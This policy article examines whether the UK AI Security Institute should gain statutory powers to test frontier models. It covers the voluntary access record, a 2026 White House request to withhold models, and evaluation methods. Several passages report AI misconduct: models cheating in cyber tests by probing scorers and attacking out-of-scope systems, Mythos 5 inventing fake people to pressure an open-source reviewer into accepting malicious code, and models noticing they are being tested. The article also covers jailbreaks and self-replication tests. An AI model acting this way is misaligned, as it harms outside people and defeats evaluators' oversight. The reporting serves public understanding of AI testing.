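# Should the UK AI Security Institute Have Legal Powers to Test Frontier AI Models?

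## What is the AI Security Institute, and what can it legally do today?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. It does this by agreement with the companies that build them. No Act of Parliament created the Institute, and no law requires a company to show it an unreleased model. There is now a serious debate about whether Parliament should change that, but it is harder to follow than it should be because "legal powers for AISI" can mean several quite different reforms.

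A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The models that qualify change every few months. In October 2026 they included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the AI minister listed among the models the Institute was then testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The developers that matter most here are Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI laboratory, and the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

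In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside body early access to a model, and the testers try to find out what harm it could do before it is released. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up the Institute, described four areas of work in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The first was whether a model makes it easier to carry out a cyberattack or obtain a biological or chemical weapon. The second was effects on society, such as manipulation and bias. The third was how well the model's safeguards withstand attacks. The fourth was loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without permission.

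The timing matters because a developer can still fix a weakness that testers find before release, or hold the model back. After release, attackers can use the model too. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

### From taskforce to institute

The Institute began as a small team called the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's AI policy catalogue entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). By the autumn it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute and would test new models before and after release. In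 the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers said they wanted to stop developers "marking their own homework".

In the original case for the Institute, DSIT explained that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. DSIT also argued that only governments could run the tests bearing on national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company can ask a model about nerve agents, but it may not know which answers are cause for concern.

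According to the same paper, the Institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe, partly because evaluations might miss what a model can do, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It would set up channels for sharing information with companies and other governments "on a voluntary basis". So the government of the day left out legal powers deliberately, designing the Institute as an expert adviser whose findings would inform any later regulation.

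The present name dates from February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), Labour's science secretary, told Parliament that he was renaming the body to reflect "the priorities they have always focussed on". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. He said the Institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The word "always" overstates the continuity, since bias and effects on democracy had appeared among the four areas in the founding paper only fifteen months earlier. The OECD describes the change as a broadening of the mandate, but it looks at least as much like a narrowing. Loss of control remained in the mandate, and Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves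 as well as from people misusing them.

A minister changed the Institute's name and remit with a written statement, which did not require a vote in Parliament.

### Staff, money and home department

DSIT said in its 2025–26 annual report that the AI Security Institute had just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The Institute had about 200 staff in total, including policy and operations, according to an advertisement for the post of director.

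The Institute's budget was £66 million in 2025–26, and DSIT's published spending plans set aside £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £240 million in total. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million for the Institute's testing and research and for work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, has chaired the Institute since its launch. In August 2026, Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped set up the Institute. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to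 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute started inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The government's web page for the Institute now reads, "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office." The Institute's own website is out of date and still describes it as a DSIT directorate. DSIT's name even appears at the foot of the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which was published on 30 November 2026.

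The July reorganisation also produced a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce of the same name. It handles the government's overall AI strategy from the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Lord Vallance, the science minister and former chief scientific adviser, chairs it.

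### What the Institute can do without anyone's permission

Under British constitutional practice, ministers can hire researchers, buy computing time or sign a cooperation agreement without a specific Act, so long as Parliament has voted the money. They need legal authority, normally from an Act, to make a private company do something against its will. The Institute does only things that need no such authority, so it can have 200 staff, a budget in the tens of millions and an international reputation without a founding statute, but it cannot require a company to give it access to a model.

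Once a company has released a model, the AI Security Institute can study the public version much as any customer could. It can also run open-weight models on its own machines without asking the developer. It has compared the cyber abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models, and found them roughly level with frontier systems released four to seven months earlier.

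The Institute has no legal right to test AI models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. If a developer refuses, the Institute cannot fine it, search its offices or delay the launch. The Institute also has no legal right to test a model that a company is using internally, whether or not the company plans to release it, or even to learn that the model exists. Other British public bodies, such as the data protection regulator, have statutory powers to demand information from companies, but those powers are for their own purposes and the Institute cannot use them.

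Ministers' statements reflect the fact that the government currently needs developers' agreement to test their models. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, which would have been unnecessary if the law guaranteed that access. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), released on 30 November, Andy Burnham "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He also called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks.

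### What the companies have promised

Companies have made promises about testing, both at two summits and in separate agreements with the British government. The wording of these promises matters more than the fact that companies made them.

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed to collaborate on testing frontier models for safety. The session produced a chair's statement, not a contract. Seven company leaders also gave the UK government statements welcoming the Institute in warm but very general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to "working with the Institute", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely". Brad Smith said that Microsoft was "committed to supporting the new Institute", and Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop workable benchmarks. None of the seven promised in those statements to hand over a model in any form.

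At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies initially signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below that level. An outsider can check whether a company has published its framework.

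The Seoul text is much weaker on outside testing. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and its examples of suitable evaluators are independent third parties, the companies' "home governments" and other bodies those governments think appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. Read literally, the text would allow either company to keep its Seoul commitments without ever giving the UK institute a model to test.

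The bilateral agreements come closer to what the Institute needs. DSIT reported that by the spring of 2026 the Institute had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The government also signed broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, which cover AI in public services and the wider economy as well as security. The Institute has a newer memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. Such arrangements give both sides named contacts and clear expectations, which is valuable when a launch is weeks away and testers need to know what they will get. But a memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, and departments tend to use one because it creates no legal obligation. If a developer withdrew, ministers could object politically but would probably have no legal claim.

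### Four different changes in the law

Suppose an American developer finishes a powerful model, plans to release it in three weeks, and tells the Institute that this time it would rather not share the model before release. Today officials can ask again, and a minister can call the chief executive. How a new law would change this depends on which reform Parliament passes.

One reform is to pass an Act that establishes the Institute and defines its functions. This would make the Institute more durable, because a minister could no longer rewrite its functions in a written statement and a Prime Minister would need Parliament's approval to abolish it. In the imagined case, however, the developer would be as free to refuse a statutory body as it is to refuse a Cabinet Office team.

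Most people who say that AISI should have "teeth" probably mean compelled access. The law would require the developer to provide the model, or information about it, and would penalise a refusal. The Institute wouldn't need its own Act, since Parliament could give the power to a minister and let the Institute's staff do the technical work. The developer could still release the model on schedule, whatever the testers found.

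Parliament could also make the companies' existing commitments binding. A developer that had promised to publish a safety framework and follow it would then break the law if it didn't. This could greatly affect how companies behave, but it might do little for the Institute because it wouldn't require government testing. If Parliament copied the wording of the Seoul commitments, the developer in the example could cite testing by an American evaluator, or argue that outside evaluation wasn't appropriate this time, and release its model lawfully.

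The most drastic change is to give someone the power to block or delay a release. That power need not go to the Institute, which has disclaimed responsibility for release decisions since its founding. A minister or regulator could hold it and act on the Institute's evidence, with the Institute remaining a scientific adviser. Only this reform could block the model's release in three weeks' time on the basis of its capabilities. But without compelled access as well, whoever held the power would have to decide based on what the developer chose to disclose.

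## How well has voluntary access worked?

The case for compelled access is much stronger if developers often refuse to share their models. Their record since 2023 is harder to establish than it should be, because no public register shows which models the Institute received, from whom and when, and much of the available information comes from newspapers quoting unnamed officials.

"Access" can also mean very different things. A developer might give the Institute a model weeks before launch with its safeguards switched off, or hand over the finished product a month after its public release. The Institute could truthfully say it had tested the model in both cases, but only in the first could its findings have changed what the developer released.

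### The first year

By the spring of 2024, Politico was reporting that the Institute had been unable to get some developers' unreleased models, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley a few months before. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that the reports, "if true", would undermine the Institute's mission, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

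The MPs asked the government for a list of the models that the Institute had tested before release, a summary of what it had found, and whether developers had made or refused to make changes as a result. They also asked the government to name any developer that had denied access and explain the developer's reasons. Computer Weekly asked the science department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share, but the department did not reply.

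The committee called a refusal a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but none of the company leaders' statements there had promised to provide a model. It is therefore hard to say whether anyone broke their word in those first months or only disappointed ministers who had overstated the deal.

In November 2024, officials said that the Institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). They said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the Institute was "world leading". The officials also wanted to work with more companies and expected the government's promised legislation to make this easier.

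Sixteen tests is a respectable total for a body that was a year old. But the MPs asked how many tests came before release and how many frontier models the Institute missed, and the total doesn't show either.

In at least two well-documented cases from that period, the British and American institutes jointly tested a model before its release. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December, and published the results of both. So by the end of 2024 two of the leading developers were allowing the pre-release testing ministers had hoped for at Bletchley, at least some of the time. The total number of models tested has since passed 30, or roughly one new model a month.

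### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025. In August, sixty MPs and peers from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at Seoul.

The complaint was mostly about publication. Google published its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks after the release, and the card contained little about safety. At the end of April, Google published fuller results that mentioned outside testers but didn't name them, so readers couldn't tell whether the Institute was among them. Google later told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the Institute only after the release.

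Google said it was honouring its commitments. On outside testing, that was arguable because the Seoul text is loose on that point. The parliamentarians' complaint about the late safety documentation was stronger. Google had labelled the March version "experimental", which may be why it delayed the full documentation, but anyone could use that version, so the label did not reduce the risk of misuse.

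This is the clearest case on record of a company releasing a frontier model before the Institute had seen it, with no sign that any government had asked it to do so. The company was Google, which is a little surprising because its AI laboratory is headquartered in London.

### The first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model, which the company launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky queries to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme it ran with the US government.

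That same month the American government imposed temporary export restrictions on both versions that effectively barred foreign users. The restrictions applied to foreigners in general and did not target the Institute, but they showed that Washington was willing to cut off a model that an American company wanted to sell abroad. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

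The Institute nonetheless had unusually deep access to Mythos 5 that summer. It ran the model 43 times on a hacking exercise, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the company's cyber safeguards were off during the tests. An ordinary customer could not have tested the model this way. The Institute also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same exercise, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The tests became notorious because in some runs the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

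But at least some of this work happened after release. The Institute's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, seven weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. The Institute had probably also seen the model before the launch, since press reports in September described the next Mythos model as the first that Anthropic had launched without giving the Institute a chance to test it.

### Mythos 5.1

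That next model came out on 1 September 2026, again in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 was available only through Anthropic's "trusted access programs", and at first only to American organisations.

The Financial Times reported the following week that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the Institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says the company had given similar American organisations access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, cites outside testing by METR, an American non-profit. The Cabinet Office's response, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), was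 that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but it did not mention the model.

The Institute could still use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like anyone else, but this was a poor substitute because the model's safeguards block many requests about hacking and biology, the subjects the Institute most wants to ask about. A tester who got a refusal would learn something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.

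Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the Institute out, but the timing could raise the suspicion that it was reacting to an embarrassing report. The Institute had published that report, on Mythos 5's behaviour in the summer tests, on 4 August. Four weeks later Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, without showing it to the Institute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put both facts in its headline but noted that Anthropic had not linked them.

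Retaliation looks unlikely, however, because Anthropic did two things that a company wanting to punish its testers would probably not have done. In the new model's system card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and cited the recent incidents in cyber tests as one reason. On 23 October it published its own study of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, alongside a separate report by the Institute.

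American pressure is the more plausible explanation, and the evidence for it arrived later in the month.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

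The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a real consideration, at least for models that are very good at hacking, because each extra copy or set of logins gives a spy another target. As another reason, the official told Politico that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", and that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

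Formally, the request was to delay Britain's access to the models until American officials had finished with them. But developers often launch a model soon after its last tests. If the American review took up the time before launch, the Institute would get the model when customers did, and a delay of a few weeks would prevent pre-launch testing just as a refusal would.

It also matters that this was a request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but the accounts based on Politico's reporting say that it asked. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic and OpenAI were legally free to refuse. But both had seen the same government bar foreigners from Anthropic's models in June, so they could not treat the request lightly.

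Butcher says the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Three pieces of evidence support this. The official described a standing policy, so it could well have applied on 1 September, three weeks before Politico's story. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic's launch announcement also said that it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that American officials had a say in who got access.

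OpenAI's Astra is the main evidence against the claim that the White House was holding back every new frontier model. OpenAI released it on 3 September and classed its cyber capability as "critical", and Jones reports that the Institute tested it that same week. The Institute may have got access only on release, American officials may have finished with the model quickly, or the policy may have been looser than the official said.

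American policy was probably the main reason Britain didn't get Mythos 5.1. But nobody has published the request or its date, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the company as having "declined to submit" the model. The evidence is too limited to treat the episode as simply a corporate refusal or simply a company obeying its government.

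### Did Anthropic withhold a second model?

On 25 September the trade site ITPro said that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The claim appears in the line under the headline of *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). If it were true, it would look like the start of a habit.

The ITPro article supports a weaker claim. It reports that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and it connects these launches to the White House request that Politico reported. ITPro had asked both companies for confirmation and had not heard back. Its headline said only that they "could" withhold models.

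There was a request to hold back new models, but no published evidence shows that the Institute was denied access to Opus 5.5 before its launch. It may have been, since the White House's policy, as the official described it, would have covered the model. But Mythos 5.1 is the only model that reporters have shown Anthropic withheld, and the ITPro line should not be counted as a second case. The line is also selective, because the same reasoning would imply that OpenAI withheld two models on the same day.

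### The reversal, and the 17 days

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give the Institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. According to Butcher, the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI when it reported the request.

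The British government confirmed the news the next day. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the Institute would be able to test the latest models. When pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reported this remark.

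The figure of 17 days, often given as the length of the interruption, is the time between Politico's story on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, so it measures how long the public knew about the problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, write that access "was restored after 17 days".

The actual gap could easily have been longer. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and pre-release testing would have had to start before then. The end date is also uncertain, because although Washington stopped objecting in October, a developer still had to send the Institute a model. No public document shows when the Institute next received an unreleased model from either company, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. But for OpenAI, the gap may have been shorter than 17 days, or may have affected no model at all.

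### What the record shows

If there were a register, it might look something like the table below, which covers the releases named above. The table leaves out the many tests that the public knows about only as part of a total.

| Release | Model and developer | What the Institute got | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | A joint test with the US institute | Yes |
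| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | A joint test with the US institute | Yes |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Access after launch | No |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Tests with cyber safeguards off | Probably, with more tests after launch |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Cyber tests | Unclear |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Nothing before launch | No |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Tests in the week of release | Unclear |
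| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unclear |

The number of unclear entries is a serious problem because Parliament is debating whether a voluntary system works and cannot find out how often it has failed. MPs asked for the relevant list in 2024. The government could publish one without new powers over companies, but developers might object to revealing that an unreleased model exists, so the government would probably have to publish each entry after the model's launch.

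Two clear failures among so few documented cases don't give a reliable failure rate, especially since newspapers report when a company withholds a model but rarely when it hands one over on time. The institute has tested more than 30 models, so the true share of refusals may be quite low.

The causes of these problems matter more than their number, and the causes have changed. In 2025 a company released a model on its own schedule and left the testers to catch up. In 2026 the pressure came mostly from the American government, through export restrictions in June and then the September request. A legal duty to share models would suit the first problem better than the second. It would give a company in a hurry a reason to wait, but a developer could also face a British duty to share a model and American pressure not to. Whether a British statute would have made any difference in September also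 depends on the reach of UK law.

There is a strong case that the voluntary system has served Britain well. Without passing a law, Britain has built a team that can test frontier models and has got developers to provide them early. Most governments have neither the team nor the early access. Bloomberg calls the Institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. In the Mythos 5 tests, a foreign company let British officials use one of the world's best hacking models with its cyber safeguards off. A legal demand might not have produced anything as useful.

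Companies presumably give the Institute access because they benefit from it. The Institute offers free testing by people with security knowledge that the companies lack, and a government's involvement makes a launch look more responsible. But these benefits are modest compared with the pressure to keep up with a competitor's launch or avoid displeasing the White House. So access will probably be good in ordinary times and fail when a release is rushed or politically sensitive, and the models released at those times may be the ones that most need testing. The cases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this, although two cases can't prove it.

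When access did fail, the Institute could do little about it. Anthropic had no obligation to explain itself to anyone in Britain and did not do so, and a minister had to lobby to change the position in Washington. Even Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think that the Institute has been "highly effective", conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They advise it to build up work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British firms that test AI systems to become trusted suppliers.

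## What can testing before release find, and what access does it need?

The value of a legal right to test models before release depends on what the tests can reveal. Among other things, the Institute has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has examined, and developers have fixed some of those weaknesses before launch. But testing cannot show that a model is safe, and how much the testers learn depends heavily on which version of the model they get and how long they have it.

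### How one evaluation runs

Staff at the AI Security Institute do most of the work before they connect to a model, including designing and reviewing the tests and even drafting the report. This saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for a tired team to choose whichever analysis gives the tidiest answer. The Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public description of the process.

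The developer then gives the Institute access to the model, normally through an application programming interface (API) that lets the Institute's computers send prompts and receive answers. The Institute uses code names for the company and the exercise, and only named staff may know the details. Ideally, the company's engineers also explain how the model works best, what safeguards they plan to use and what their own tests found.

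The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model that a determined user could get. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model software tools and look for ways past its refusals. They practise on separate tasks to avoid tuning the model to the scored ones. Testers who skip elicitation will probably underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a case in which two weeks of this work raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

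The scored tests come in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they find something worrying, specialists spend another week or two devising attacks for that model. The most serious cases need full probing by outside experts, and sometimes trials with human volunteers, which take several weeks more. A thorough investigation could therefore take more than a month, though the Institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards.

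The Institute reports its findings to the developer before launch, and the developer decides what to do about them. The Institute also wants companies to promise not to log its test questions, because a company that kept them could train its next model on the answers, even by accident.

### What the tests have found

The cyber tests come in two main forms. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks suited to someone in their first years in the job, and two years later the best models at that time completed half.

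Progress since then has been faster still. When the Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came before Mythos 5, in April 2026, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model had completed a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it was inside their networks, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

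The Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology. People with doctorates scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models overtook the biologists in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%. Answering questions is very different from making a weapon, so the Institute also studied what people could do with a model's help. Non-experts who used a model to plan a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with people who had only the internet. The uncertainty is wide (2.8 to 7.9 times), but even the low end is a large effect.

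Testing has made its clearest difference to released models by changing their safeguards. The Institute looks for a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests, and it has found one for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks are getting harder to find, at least in biology. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse are often much weaker.

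CEPA, an American think tank, reports that the Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Anthropic says that the British and American institutes tested several versions of its safeguards, and that their findings helped the company strengthen them.

The GPT-5.5 case in spring 2026 was less satisfactory. The Institute spent six hours building a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the version it sent back was misconfigured, so the Institute could not check whether the final set-up worked. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's claim that it fixed this serious flaw.

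Loss of control is the hardest area to test, because the worst outcomes have not happened and testers have to look for the abilities that would precede them. On simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. Models did worse at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running.

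Stronger evidence came by accident from the July 2026 tests that went wrong on the live internet. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted outside the tests' limits in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it, who refused to approve it. The Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in September testers found that GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

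### Grades of access

Testers who have only the public version of a model can attack its safeguards, but, as with Fable 5.1, they learn little about what the model could do without them.

How much testers need a special version depends on the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the trained parameters, by 27 July. The Institute tested it jointly with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published the results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so the testers had little need for a special version in their cyber tests.

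On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. But the agencies could run only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. They still produced a useful answer within a week. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

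For the best-defended models, testers need both the version customers will get and one with the refusals reduced or the filters switched off. Comparing the two shows how much an attacker would gain by breaking the safeguards. OpenAI supplied both versions of GPT-5.5. In 2025 it also gave the Institute unreleased prototypes and internal policy guidance, as part of a collaboration on biological safeguards that was not tied to any one launch.

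Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. Testers who read this text can see whether a model noticed the test or considered breaking the rules, which its final answer may not show. Developers don't always provide the reasoning in full. Permission to fine-tune a model, or train it further, also helps testers find out what abilities a skilled user could add. The Institute says it often doesn't get this permission and may underestimate some models as a result.

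Access to the weights would let testers examine a model's internal activity as it runs. The Institute has trained detectors that use this activity to spot when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. In small models, the detectors held up better on difficult tasks than monitoring the model's text did, but they were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The benefit is modest for now, and a copy of the weights would be a very attractive target for theft. The case for routinely demanding the weights therefore looks weak, although it could quickly become stronger if the detectors improve.

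Testers also need to know how a company uses a model before releasing it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves harmfully of its own accord, before staff could use it. Outsiders learn about such checks only if the company describes them. The Institute has begun to test some companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging "during AI development itself". Testing in the last weeks before a public launch may come too late for those risks.

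Deeper access also requires more from the tester. In the July tests, the Institute had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only at the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 during that pause. Even if Anthropic had provided the model, the Institute might not have been able to run its most demanding cyber tests on it.

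### Models that cheat, and models that notice

A week before the incident, the Institute had published a study of whether models cheat in its cyber tests. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. All five models tested, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, tried to cheat. They searched the web for solutions, probed the scoring software and attacked computers that were not part of the exercise. One model, given a task that a set-up error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's own systems.

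The Institute ran 475 tests per model, according to *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its tests, or 67 runs. That count is a minimum because the automated monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some.

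Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas the usual worry is that a model will look less capable. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability result and that, to their knowledge, this review has missed no successful cheats. Such reading takes time, which is scarce before a launch. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helped only sometimes, because they often wrote none about the forbidden step and the Institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

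A model that recognises a test might also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, a company that tests for deception, found clear signs in GPT-5.5's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. In one test of whether it would underperform on purpose, it expressed this suspicion in 52% of samples. It passed that test almost perfectly, but the result is hard to interpret because the model so often suspected it was being tested. Models can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 an agent inside one of the Institute's sealed test environments identified the organisation by name.

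None of this shows that models are hiding dangerous abilities. The Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose and found none, though the search could have missed a model that didn't write down its intention. The evidence supports trusting a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that doesn't. If a tester gets a model to do something dangerous, and has checked that the model did not cheat, then the model can do it. If the tester fails, the model may be incapable, the tester may have run out of time, or the model may have held back because it was being tested.

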